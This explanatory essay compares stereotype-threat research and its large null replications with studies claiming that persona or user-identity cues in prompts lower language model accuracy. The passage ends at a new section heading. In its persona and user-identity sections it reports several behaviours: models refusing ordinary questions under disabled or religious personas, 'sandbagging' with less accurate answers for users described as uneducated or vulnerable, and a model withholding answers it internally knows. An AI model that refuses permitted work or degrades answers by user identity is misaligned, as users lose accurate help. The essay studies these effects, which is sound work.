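# Testing whether context cues degrade AI model performance: lessons from the stereotype threat replications

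## Stereotype threat and the similar claim about AI models

Stereotype threat is the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. The psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995 and claimed that when a test brings the stereotype to mind, the people it concerns score lower than they otherwise would. The early experiments were small and had striking results. Later experiments, which were larger and had plans fixed in advance, mostly found no such effect, and psychologists still disagree about what that means. Since about 2023, computer scientists have similarly claimed that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do worse on a test when their instructions contain an identity, a threat or an emotional appeal. Researchers who want to check this claim can draw on thirty years of attempts to test stereotype threat.

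### The founding experiments

*Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* (Steele and Aronson, 1995) begins with the observation that Black students in American colleges get lower grades on average than white students who entered with the same score on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Unequal preparation cannot be the whole explanation, because the SAT score already reflects it. Steele and Aronson proposed that a Black student facing a hard test of ability also worries that a poor result will seem to confirm a stereotype about Black people's intelligence, and that this worry draws attention away from the questions. They proposed that a student only has to know about the stereotype, not believe it, to be affected.

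In their first study, 114 Black and white Stanford undergraduates had 30 minutes for 30 verbal problems. Most of the problems came from study guides for the graduate school admissions test, and only about 30% of earlier test-takers had solved them. Everyone got the same problems and the same warning that they would not solve many, and only the description of the test differed. One group heard that it was a genuine test of their verbal abilities and limitations. A second group heard that the study was about how people solve problems and that nobody would evaluate their ability. The third group heard much the same as the second but was also encouraged to treat the test as a challenge. A *cue* is a piece of context that an experimenter adds or changes in this way.

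Steele and Aronson adjusted each score for the student's SAT result, to compare how students did relative to what the SAT predicted. After this adjustment, Black students who heard the test described as a measure of ability solved fewer problems than white students who heard the same description, and fewer than Black students who heard the problem-solving description. The share of attempted problems that students got right, adjusted the same way, was 42% for Black students under the ability description and 55% under the problem-solving one. For white students, it was 52% under both.

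The evidence was weaker for the theory's main prediction, that the ability description hurts Black students *more than* white students. The statistical test of that difference fell well short of the usual standard. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 40 women, ten for each combination of race and description, and this time the difference was clear. Black women under the ability description also worked more slowly, spending 94 seconds on each of the first five problems, compared with 71 seconds for Black women under the other description. A questionnaire after the test showed no difference in anxiety.

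Two further studies examined the stereotype itself. In the third, students expected a test but never took it. Black students who expected a test of ability completed more word fragments with race-related words, and only 25% of them chose to state their race on a form, while everyone in the other groups did. The fourth study used the question about race as the cue. All students heard the harmless description, and half had to state their race just before starting. With eleven students per group, Black students who answered the question scored lower than both Black students who never saw it and white students who answered it. In a follow-up with 20 Black students, those who stated their race solved an average of 4.4 problems, while the others solved 7.7.

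Steven Spencer, Steele and Diane Quinn applied the idea to women and mathematics in 1999. *Stereotype Threat*, a teaching text by Ehrhardt, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Ninković, describes their three experiments. The first gave maths problems to equal numbers of men and women, all above average in the subject. The two sexes did about equally well on the easier problems, but men did better on the advanced ones. Either a real difference in ability at the top or a fear of confirming the stereotype could explain that result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers told half of the participants in the second experiment that the test showed gender differences and the other half that it showed none. Women scored significantly lower than men after the first message, and about the same as men after the second. The third experiment compared the "no differences" message with no mention of gender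 and found the same pattern, which suggested that an ordinary hard maths test can create the threat even when nobody mentions gender.

The idea spread quickly. Jussim (2015), in *Is Stereotype Threat Overcooked, Overstated, and Oversold?*, counted more than 5,000 citations of the 1995 paper. Although a critic, he found the attention understandable, because educators had spent half a century failing to close racial gaps in achievement and a change of wording seemed to do it. Steele's *A threat in the air* (1997) set out the general theory and applied it to the barriers that African Americans face in school and women face in advanced quantitative fields. Wax, in another critical essay, *Stereotype Threat*, called it a favoured explanation for men's lead in maths and science careers. The theory also offered some hope, since a testing situation is easier to change than a society. Popular accounts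 oversimplified the result. In Steele and Aronson's study, the Black students had lower SAT scores on average, and the two groups performed equally only after a statistical adjustment for that difference. Scientific American's *Performance without Anxiety* instead reported that the researchers tested students "matched by SAT scores", and that Black students' scores "leaped to the same level" as white students' once the test's description changed.

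### How researchers test a language model

A language model takes in text, called the *prompt*, and produces more text. The prompt often has two parts, a system prompt with standing instructions and a user message with the question. To measure what a model can do, researchers give it a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Each question or task is an *item*, and each pass of the model over an item is a *run*. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 25%.

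Accuracy varies by chance for two reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. The items are also only some of the possible questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the score on an item as the model's average score on that item plus a random remainder. Extra runs shrink the remainder, but only extra items reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

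*Context-triggered degradation* is a drop in a model's accuracy on the same items when the prompt includes a cue. The drop must be larger than chance would explain, and the cue must not change the task, for example by making the question ambiguous or asking for a different kind of answer. Researchers measure the drop against a *comparison prompt*, which either omits the cue or replaces it with something neutral, and report the *accuracy difference* in percentage points. A model that gets 80% with the comparison prompt and 77% with the cue has an accuracy difference of −3 points.

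*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) used a simple version of this design. Its cue was a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The table shows its two system prompts with an invented item and a shortened instruction.

| Part of the prompt | Comparison prompt | Prompt with the cue |
|---|---|---|
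| System prompt | You are a helpful assistant. | You are an Asian student. |
| Instruction | Choose the best of the four answers. | Choose the best of the four answers. |
| Item | A coat costs $40. The shop takes 25% off. What is the new price? | A coat costs $40. The shop takes 25% off. What is the new price? |
| Options | A. $10  B. $15  C. $30  D. $35 | A. $10  B. $15  C. $30  D. $35 |
| Correct answer | C | C |

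A model that picks C on the left and D on the right gets this item wrong only with the cue. One such item is weak evidence that the cue hurts performance, because the same model may gain an item elsewhere. Poonia and Jain ran both prompts over 14,042 MMLU questions with Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model by current standards. It got 262 questions right only with the comparison prompt and 227 right only with the cue. The net loss with the cue was 35 questions, or 0.25 percentage points of accuracy.

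Other studies have reported far larger falls. In one example from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered a maths question correctly in the persona of an able-bodied person but declined to answer it in the persona of a physically disabled person. The identity can be suggested by a user's name or earlier conversation, or stated outright in the prompt. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) calls each of these a persona cue and notes that studies have typically tried only one.

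### The statistical terms

Both literatures rely on the same handful of statistical ideas, and the experiments above can illustrate most of them.

The *effect size d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Here, d is negative when the cue lowers scores. In the follow-up to Steele and Aronson's fourth study, the cue group solved 3.3 fewer problems than the comparison group. If each group had ten students, the published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 problems and a d of about −1.05. With an effect this large, the average student in the cue group would score below roughly 85% of the comparison group.

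A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For that follow-up, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 6.3 problems lost, so the data fit a trivial effect nearly as well as a very large one. The interval for Poonia and Jain's accuracy difference is narrow but includes zero, running from a fall of 0.56 points to a rise of 0.06.

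The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the cue had no effect. In Poonia and Jain's data, the answers to 489 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the cue replaced the comparison prompt. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as the observed 262 to 227 would occur about 12% of the time, so p is about 0.12. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the cue has no effect, and a large p-value does not show that the effect is zero.

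*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will get a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. With ten people per group and a true d of −0.5, a moderate effect, power is below 20%, and reaching 80% takes about 64 people per group. With ten per group, a difference also has to be at least 0.94 standard deviations to reach significance, so every significant result will look large, whatever the true effect is.

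An *interaction* is a difference in a cue's effect between groups, tasks or models. Stereotype threat predicts one. In Steele and Aronson's first study, Black students' share of correct answers was about 13 percentage points lower with the ability description, while white students' share was no lower. The interaction is the difference between those two changes. It is harder to estimate than either change alone because it combines the noise from four groups rather than two. For the number of problems solved, the paper reports p < .19 for the interaction in the first study and p < .01 in the second.

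A *moderator* is a condition said to make an effect stronger, weaker or absent. Steele and Aronson thought the test probably had to be frustratingly hard for the threat to arise, which makes difficulty a moderator. For language models, size might be a proposed moderator if the cue lowers the scores of small models but not those of large ones.

*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, and it inflates the average published effect. Suppose twenty laboratories test a cue that has no effect. On average, one will get p below 0.05 by chance, and if only that laboratory publishes, the only study in the literature will report an effect.

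*Preregistration* is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis, made before the researchers see the data. In the first 1995 study, after the interaction fell short of statistical significance, Steele and Aronson ran a second test that left out the challenge group, and that one came closer (p < .08). They reported this openly, but many papers don't. A preregistration lets readers see which analyses came first.

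### The same form, and possibly different causes

In both claims, the task stays the same, something in the context changes, and the score falls. The evidence for each is a comparison of scores with and without the cue, and much the same problems can spoil it: too few observations, a comparison condition that differs in more than the cue, or an analysis chosen after seeing the results. However, a student cannot retake a test as if for the first time, so psychologists randomly assign different people to each condition. Researchers testing a model can give it the same item under both prompts as often as they like.

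This evidence doesn't show whether the two effects, if they exist, share a cause. Steele and Aronson's explanation requires a person who belongs to the group, knows the stereotype and cares about doing well. They thought that such students kept trying hard but worked inefficiently because they divided their attention between the problem and what their frustration might imply about them. A model that reads "You are an Asian student" doesn't belong to the group, and its score could fall for reasons unrelated to worry. In one instruction, Gupta and colleagues told the model that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." A model that then did worse may have been imitating a person whom its training text portrays as less able, which would be a serious bias but a different process from exam anxiety. Poonia and Jain found that early layers in their small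 models process the identity word and that later attention layers use the result when the model chooses an answer. This is one way a word in the prompt can change an answer, and it would look much the same for a word with no stereotype attached.

The evidence on one claim therefore does not settle the other. A persona prompt could lower a model's accuracy even if stereotype threat has no effect on people's scores, and a reliable fall in a model's accuracy would not show that stereotype threat affects people.

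## What repeat tests of stereotype threat found

Steele and Aronson's experiments were small and were not preregistered. From the 2010s on, psychologists ran larger, preregistered repeat tests. Some were *direct replications*, new studies that follow the original procedure as closely as possible, while others tested the same idea with new materials. Several were also *registered reports*, articles that a journal accepts based on the study plan, before any results exist, and publishes whatever the results are.

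Most of the large repeat tests concern women or girls and maths, and these found effects close to zero. There has been much less of this work on Black students, the group in the 1995 experiments.

### Women and girls taking maths tests

Katherine Finnigan and Katherine Corker published one of the first preregistered tests of stereotype threat in 2016. It built on two experiments by Chalabaev, Major and colleagues (2012), which had suggested that a *performance-avoidance goal*, where a person aims not to do worse than others, protects women from the threat. Finnigan had described the new work in a 2015 undergraduate thesis, *Do Different Types of Threat Moderate the Effect of Performance-Avoidance Goals*. The participants were 590 American women who took a survey through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey followed the design of the earlier experiments and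 used two kinds of threat. Finnigan found no significant effect of the threat or the goal, and no interaction between them, even with several controls for the women's experience of maths.

Researchers have little control over how seriously people take a test in an online survey, but the next large study took place in ordinary classrooms. In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, a registered report, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch pupils, most of them 13 or 14 years old, in 86 classes at 21 schools. They chose nearly every feature of the design to make the effect easier to detect. They picked classes from the two highest school tracks because the theory predicts the largest effect among students who care about the subject. Boys and girls sat the test together, and pupils lost marks for wrong answers, because earlier studies had linked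 both conditions to stronger effects.

Each pupil opened an envelope with a 20-question maths test and a short introduction. All the introductions described the test as a measure of ability that had predicted success in final exams. Half added that boys and girls had scored differently on it in a recent study, without mentioning who did better, and the other half that boys and girls had scored equally well. The researchers randomised pupils within each class, so both versions went to pupils with the same teacher in the same room.

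The researchers planned to test at least 946 girls. To detect an effect of d = −0.30, 278 girls would have been enough if their scores were independent. But classmates tend to have similar scores, so each additional girl from the same class adds less information, and they multiplied 278 by 3.4 to compensate. The final sample was 1,036 girls.

Girls who read that the sexes differed scored 9.10 on average after a correction for guessing, and girls who read that there was no difference scored 9.31. The effect size was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.07. The interval excludes both the −0.30 that the researchers had planned for and −0.22, the average of earlier experiments with schoolgirls. Boys' scores hardly changed either. Once the analysis allowed for differences between classes, boys lost slightly more than girls, the opposite of the predicted pattern, but the difference was well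 within chance. Boys outscored girls overall by 0.37 standard deviations.

The researchers also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 28 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it lowered only girls' scores. This figure depends partly on which effect sizes the second hypothesis allows for, so it is stronger evidence against a sizeable effect than against a tiny one.

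Defenders of the theory often answer a null result by arguing that the effect appears only in certain people or on certain tests. Flore and colleagues had therefore chosen four moderators in advance, each with some support in earlier work:

- how much pupils valued and enjoyed maths
- how important being a girl or a boy was to their self-image
- how anxious maths made them
- how difficult the questions were

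None of the four detectably changed the effect. The evidence on self-image is the weakest, because many pupils found that questionnaire confusing and its reliability was low.

The researchers then checked other possible explanations for the missing effect. Most pupils (84%) correctly recalled whether the message said boys and girls had scored equally, and removing those who failed a check on their reading didn't change the result. Only a small share of the girls thought boys were usually better at such tests, but even those girls showed no effect. The 872 pupils who identified most strongly with maths showed none either. The average pupil got around 60% of the questions right, so the test may have been too easy, but the ten hardest questions gave the same result as the rest. Most of these follow-up analyses use only part of the data, which makes them less precise than the main one.

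The low stakes are harder to dismiss, because the test did not count towards anyone's grades and pupils may not have tried as hard as in a real exam. But most of the experiments that found an effect also had low stakes. Flore and colleagues point to a handful of studies that raised the stakes, either by placing a subtle cue before a real placement test or by paying for correct answers, and found little or no effect. Defenders of the theory reply that a real exam threatens everyone in the stereotyped group, so no comparison condition is free of threat. If they're right, comparing two versions of a real exam can't reveal the threat.

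One possible explanation for the result is that Dutch pupils, or pupils of that generation, are not sensitive to the stereotype. About 83% of the schools in the original random sample declined to take part, so the researchers recruited whichever schools were willing, and large cities were underrepresented. The study is good evidence that a common version of the cue has little or no effect on the maths scores of girls like these, but the researchers did not present it as a verdict on stereotype threat in general.

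### Repeating one experiment in several laboratories

A critic of the Dutch study could still object that it never repeated any one successful experiment. Andrea Stoevenbelt and a group that included Flore and Wicherts repeated a well-known study of American college students. In that study, Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005), *Knowing is half the battle*, men and women worked on the same difficult maths problems under three descriptions. One group was told that the problems were a problem-solving task, and another that they were a maths test. A third group was told that they were a maths test but also learned briefly about stereotype threat and how it could affect women's performance. Women did worse than men when told only that it was a maths test, and the explanation of stereotype threat removed the difference. The result appealed to teachers because the explanation took only a few sentences.

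Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in several laboratories under a plan fixed in advance. They found no significant interaction between gender and the description of the test. For both the original and the replication, the table shows the effect on women, measured as the difference between women in the threat condition and women in the other conditions.

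| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 45 | 822 |
| Effect size d | −0.82 | −0.006 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.45 to −0.18 | −0.15 to 0.14 |
| Share of the comparison group scoring above the average woman under threat | 79% | 50% |

The two intervals do not overlap. The weakest effect in the original interval is −0.18, and the strongest loss in the new one is −0.15, so the new data rule out the entire original range at the 95% level. They also rule out an effect of −0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, but not a still smaller one. If the true effect were −0.10, the average woman under threat would score below about 54% of the comparison group instead of 50%. An effect that size could matter in an exam that millions of people take, but it could not explain the 2005 result.

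The original sample was also so small that only a large estimate could have reached significance. If the 45 women were spread evenly over the three conditions, the estimate had to be at least about 0.64 standard deviations.

Women in the replication scored lower than men overall (d = −0.37, interval −0.49 to −0.25), so the tests were precise enough to detect a moderate difference between groups. Average scores also varied between laboratories and with the mix of men and women, but neither factor changed the interaction between gender and threat. This makes it less likely that averaging hid a strong effect in some laboratories.

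These figures come from a version of the paper with eight replications and 1,502 participants, including men. A later version has nine replications, 1,709 participants, and the same conclusion. *Стереотипы не влияют на женскую успешность в математике?* ("Do stereotypes not affect women's success in mathematics?"), a Russian commentary, quotes the later version at length. According to those passages, Toni Schmader, one of the original researchers, supplied the materials and original data and gave detailed feedback on the plan. This makes it hard to argue that the new team misunderstood the procedure.

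The replication used new maths tests, an important difference from the original. The team wrote them because they were unsure how the American questions would work in Europe, and they acknowledge that the new tests may have been too easy to produce the effect. They also note that many participants did not finish, which makes the difficulty hard to judge. The participants were all American or Western European students. An advocate of the theory could reasonably ask for a harder test, though the Dutch study had already analysed its hardest questions separately and found no effect.

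### The thinner evidence on race

Together, these three studies tested about 2,400 women and girls. No finished study of Black students is nearly as large, although the theory began with research on Black students.

In *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022) ran laboratory experiments at a historically Black university in Texas. Students answered 18 verbal questions from the Graduate Record Examinations, the graduate school admissions test that Steele and Aronson had also drawn on. Before the test, the researchers reminded some students of their race. They also varied who ran the session, because they expected a white man to be more threatening than a Black woman. Neither the reminder nor the experimenter significantly changed the number of correct answers.

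This result could mean that the cue does not affect Black students' scores anywhere, or that a historically Black university protects its students from the threat. Alston and colleagues had expected that such a university might help, since students there see more Black teachers and more successful people from their own group. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not include students at a mostly white university. In a university news story (Hubbard, 2022, *Research*), Darity stressed that the findings came from a single institution and treated protection as a question for further work. According to Duke Today (2022), nobody yet knows how such protection would work.

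A smaller study, Henderson's doctoral dissertation *Black racial identity protecting against stereotype threat on collegiate academic achievement*, tested 119 Black students from across the United States. They completed a verbal test and a questionnaire about racial identity, in an order that depended on their group. The threat had no significant effect on scores overall. A model that added interactions with racial identity did reach significance, but interactions are hard to estimate with so few people. Even for the simple comparison, two groups of about 60 give only around a one in five chance of detecting an effect of −0.2. This null result is therefore much less informative than the one in the maths replication.

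A far larger study has been under way for years. The Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, selected it in 2018. In *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations*, Forscher, Taylor and colleagues (2020) planned to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the plan in October 2020, agreeing in principle to publish the results. Recruitment was slow and expensive. In *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project*, Coles (2022) reported 1,025 participants by the end of October 2022, against a minimum goal of 2,000, and asked the public for donations.

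The study's results do not appear to have been published yet. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* page lists a 2019 preprint of the plan and no results. In early 2026 Mary Murphy, one of the study's authors, wrote that perhaps the largest test of the link between stereotype threat and Black students' scores was still in progress. Until the study's results appear, the null findings for women and maths are weak grounds for a conclusion about race, because the stereotypes differ and their effects may too.

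### The dispute since the replications

Michael Inzlicht helped build the field and edited a well-known book on stereotype threat. In an essay from around September 2024, he described the theory as a fallen idol that had been "teetering for years". In *Does Data Matter in Psychology?*, Inzlicht (2025) complained that psychologists set data aside when they contradict their own experience. He recalled a prominent Black professor who could not make sense of his doubts because she had felt stereotype threat herself.

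Her experience and his doubts are at least partly compatible, because a person can feel the threat and still score as well as before. This distinction is central to Murphy's defence of the theory, *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She wrote it in early 2026, after a newsletter republished Inzlicht's essay as "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat". She argues that the experience of threat is real and nearly universal, and that lower test scores are only one possible consequence, occurring only when the test is hard and something is at stake. Inzlicht (2026) replied in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* that the theory used to be about gaps in test scores and now seemed to be about how people feel in uncomfortable rooms.

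Murphy accepts that the early studies were too small, but she offers another explanation for the failed replications. She argues that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened since the 1990s, partly because schools and families took the research seriously, so a cue that once lowered scores may no longer do so. Few of the Dutch girls thought boys were better at maths, which fits this account. But it is hard to test now because nobody ran large preregistered experiments in the 1990s. We would expect a small positive study from that time and a later large null one whether the effect had faded or never existed. Murphy also cites a forthcoming analysis of many studies in which the effect declined for women but persisted for Black people. The large study of Black students could check with new data whether it persisted for them.

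One critic who commented under Murphy's essay offered a bet on that study, expecting the average effect on performance to be smaller than a correlation of 0.10, or roughly a d of 0.2. In another comment, a co-author of the 1999 experiments on women and maths, evidently Steven Spencer, argued that the theory was originally about Black students' grades and dropout rates, and that Steele had described it in 1992 without predicting anything about test scores. On this view, programmes that try to make students feel valued at school are as important a test of the theory as the laboratory experiments are. His point about the theory's history is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that a few words before a test lower the score.

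*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication by Stoevenbelt and colleagues, calls the replication the most rigorous test so far of a typical stereotype threat effect on women's maths scores. Its author is less interested in whether stereotype threat exists than in whether the theory can predict when it will impair performance. If the effect depends on a particular population or setting, researchers have to name it beforehand and then show the effect there. The commentary also extends this doubt to other brief changes to a test's context, whose effects have often turned out smaller and less general than psychologists first assumed.

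## What has been claimed about cues in prompts, and how the claims fared

Claims about cues in prompts have followed a course similar to that of stereotype threat, but within a few years. Someone reports a striking result on one model, and later tests find something smaller or more mixed. The later tests are rarely direct replications, because researchers have usually moved on to other models and questions. They also lag behind model releases, and some papers from late 2026 still test models released in 2024.

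### Telling the model who it is

The best-known study of persona prompts is still by Gupta and colleagues. They compared 19 personas that differed in disability, religion, race, gender or politics, using questions from 24 datasets: 22 MMLU subjects, a set of sports questions and a set of programming tasks. They mainly tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, but also GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 70B and a later version of ChatGPT-3.5. They assigned each persona with three differently worded instructions and ran each instruction three times, so every score is an average over nine runs. For comparison, they used a "Human" persona, which scored about the same as no persona.

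With ChatGPT-3.5, the physically disabled and religious personas each scored on average more than 35% below the human persona. These drops are relative, so if the model got 60% of the questions right as a human, it would get less than 39% right as a religious person. The religious persona's largest drop was 69%, on college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall, and the woman persona scored highest of all, which a simple analogy with stereotype threat would not predict.

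Many of the errors were refusals, like the earlier maths example. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for the personas based on race, gender or politics. To check for effects other than refusals, the researchers compared five pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered under both. The gap for the disabled persona shrank, but some large differences remained. On college maths, for instance, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona. That figure comes from a single run with one instruction and is one of 120 such comparisons, so it probably overstates the typical difference.

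The paper also reports that 80% of the personas showed bias in ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% in GPT-4-Turbo. A persona counted as biased if its accuracy dropped significantly on at least one dataset. If researchers tested 24 datasets separately at the usual 5% level, a persona with no effect would still show a significant drop on at least one about 45% of the time, although a stricter test would make this rarer. But chance can't explain the main result, which is that the disabled, religious and atheist personas each did significantly worse on at least 20 of the 24 datasets.

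The wording mattered a lot. With one of the three instructions, the average fall for the disabled persona was 53%, compared with 40% across all three. Adding a request not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, made little difference. Giving the persona a relevant job, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, did help. This supports the idea that the model was imitating the persona, since the job title implied that the person knew the subject.

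Newer models show much smaller differences between personas. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, used one of the same three instructions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They mainly studied how models with different personas influence one another, but they also measured each persona's accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The gap between the best and worst of five gender personas was 2.2 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model, and for four racial personas it was 3.3 to 5.7 points. The best and worst of several scores always differ somewhat, and with a few hundred questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about this size.

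One number in the same table doesn't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with a gender persona differed by 18.0 points on average from its accuracy with no persona, while the five gender personas were within 4.4 points of one another. The table doesn't give the direction of the difference, and the accompanying text describes accuracy as relatively stable without mentioning this result. The number could be an error. If it is correct, all five gender personas had large, similar effects on this model's accuracy.

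A study of cultural knowledge found a clearer version of that pattern. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. They put them to eight models in three combinations of English and Igbo, with no persona and with ten Nigerian ones, such as a professor or a widowed woman from a particular state. The effect depended on the model:

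- Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, and GPT-4o mini gained 1.6.
- AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African data, lost about five to six points with every persona, and Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy with nine of the ten.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3 8B Lite showed no significant change with any persona.
- GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, but about 60% of its answers were empty because it had used up its word allowance on reasoning, so this figure says little about personas.

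The choice of persona mattered most in Llama 3.1 8B, but even there the best and worst personas were only 4.7 points apart, and all ten scored higher than the prompt without a persona. Uzor and colleagues doubt that the personas gave the model any cultural knowledge. They think the extra instruction made it answer more carefully.

Flattering personas can lower accuracy too. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) covers six models prompted with personas such as an expert in maths or the humanities. Every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, and the shortest lowered it least. On a benchmark that grades the quality of written answers, long expert personas helped in five of eight categories. Experts are not stereotyped as bad at their own subject, so a drop in accuracy under a persona prompt does not by itself show that a stereotype was the cause,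 since the extra text may be responsible.

The later studies don't overturn Gupta and colleagues' result for ChatGPT-3.5, since none repeated it with the same model and personas. None tested personas based on disability or religion, for which Gupta and colleagues found the largest drops in performance. But the later studies give little reason to expect personas based on race or gender to reduce newer models' performance by a third.

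### Telling the model who is asking

Imitation is a less likely explanation when the cue describes the user, because the model is still supposed to answer as itself.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues made an early claim that models give more incorrect answers to users who are described as uneducated. In their experiment, as described by Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user preceded each question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Perez and colleagues saw the result as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On this view, a model repeats a misconception because it predicts that an uneducated user will believe it. Perez and colleagues called this *sandbagging*, a term that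 researchers now use more broadly for any deliberate underperformance.

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues later reported similar results for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin, and all three models were significantly less accurate for users the researchers considered vulnerable. The models also withheld information from these users and talked down to them more often. Refusals and wrong answers both lower a score, as they did in the study by Gupta and colleagues, but they need different fixes.

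Newer work suggests that a model may hold the correct answer internally and still not give it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy varied when the same questions came with different stated user identities. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact directly from the model's internal activity. Its results indicated that the model held about the same information whoever was asking, so the stated identity seems to have changed which answer the model gave.

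People don't usually state their education or nationality in a prompt, but their writing may reveal it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) produced 190,911 versions of about 174,000 real requests for writing help, varying the fluency of the English, and gave them to 34 openly available models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but their answers mirrored the vocabulary and style of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. This matters to anyone who writes in a second language, but it is weaker evidence that context cues degrade performance, because rewriting a request changes the task. A model that matches the style of a simple request may also be doing what the user wants.

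The same problem affects studies that signal a user's race through dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of signalling the same group. African American English lowered the prompt's reading level, earlier conversation raised it, and the type of cue explained 45% of the variation. Where race had a significant effect, the model's answers followed the race it inferred more closely than the race the researchers meant to signal. Two studies of the effect of race can therefore get different results just because they signalled race differently.

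### A repeat test of five prompting claims

Vaugrante and colleagues chose five well-known claims to check whether research on language models was heading for a replication crisis like the one in psychology. Four were about ways to improve a model's answers: asking it to think step by step, giving it an expert persona, adding an emotional appeal, and repeating the question. The fifth, sandbagging, was about a cue that makes answers worse.

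In June 2024, the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on questions from five reasoning benchmarks. Many published benchmark questions are flawed (punctuation problems alone affected 10.9% of those in one benchmark), so they selected 150 questions by hand from each, 750 in all. Each model answered every question with and without the added text, and the researchers double-checked the marking by hand.

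Few of the prompt changes made a significant difference. On average, thinking step by step barely changed accuracy, while the expert persona and the emotional appeal each raised it by about 1 point. The two kinds of user biography each lowered it by about 1 point, and the models did very slightly better for uneducated users than for educated ones. The main exception was repeating the question, which significantly helped the two Llama models.

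These averages are fairly precise, but results for a single model on a single benchmark are not. Llama 3 70B scored 8.67 points higher on one benchmark when it thought step by step, and even that difference was not significant (p = .14). The table gives rough estimates of the size of effect the study could detect, assuming that about 80% of the answers were correct.

| Comparison | Answers per condition | Smallest difference that would be significant | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
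|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one benchmark | 150 | 9 points | 13 points |
| One model, all benchmarks | 750 | 4 points | 6 points |
| All six models, all benchmarks | 4,500 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

The last row somewhat overstates the study's precision because it treats six models' answers to the same question as independent. Even so, the study is good evidence that user biographies didn't lower accuracy by more than about 3 points on average across these models and questions. It could easily have missed a 5-point drop in one model or a much larger drop on a single benchmark.

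A different analysis of the same answers would have been able to detect smaller effects. The published statistics are consistent with an ordinary chi-squared test, which treats the answers with and without the cue as if they came from different questions. Uzor and colleagues instead counted the answers that changed in each direction, which removes the variation in difficulty between questions.

Vaugrante and colleagues' result on sandbagging may be compatible with that of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, even though the two seem to conflict and both teams tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Vaugrante and colleagues used reasoning problems, while the original claim was about common misconceptions, where a model could plausibly adapt its answer to what the user believes. An uneducated user is no more likely than an educated one to want the wrong answer to a sum. The test on reasoning problems makes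 it unlikely that a user's biography has a large general effect on reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about misconceptions.

They also point out that a claim could have been true of older models and no longer hold. Newer models often reason step by step without being asked, so telling them to may add nothing. Murphy similarly suggests that the stereotype behind stereotype threat has weakened since the 1990s. Whether an effect has changed over time is easier to check for language models, at least when the old model can still be run.

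### The winter break idea

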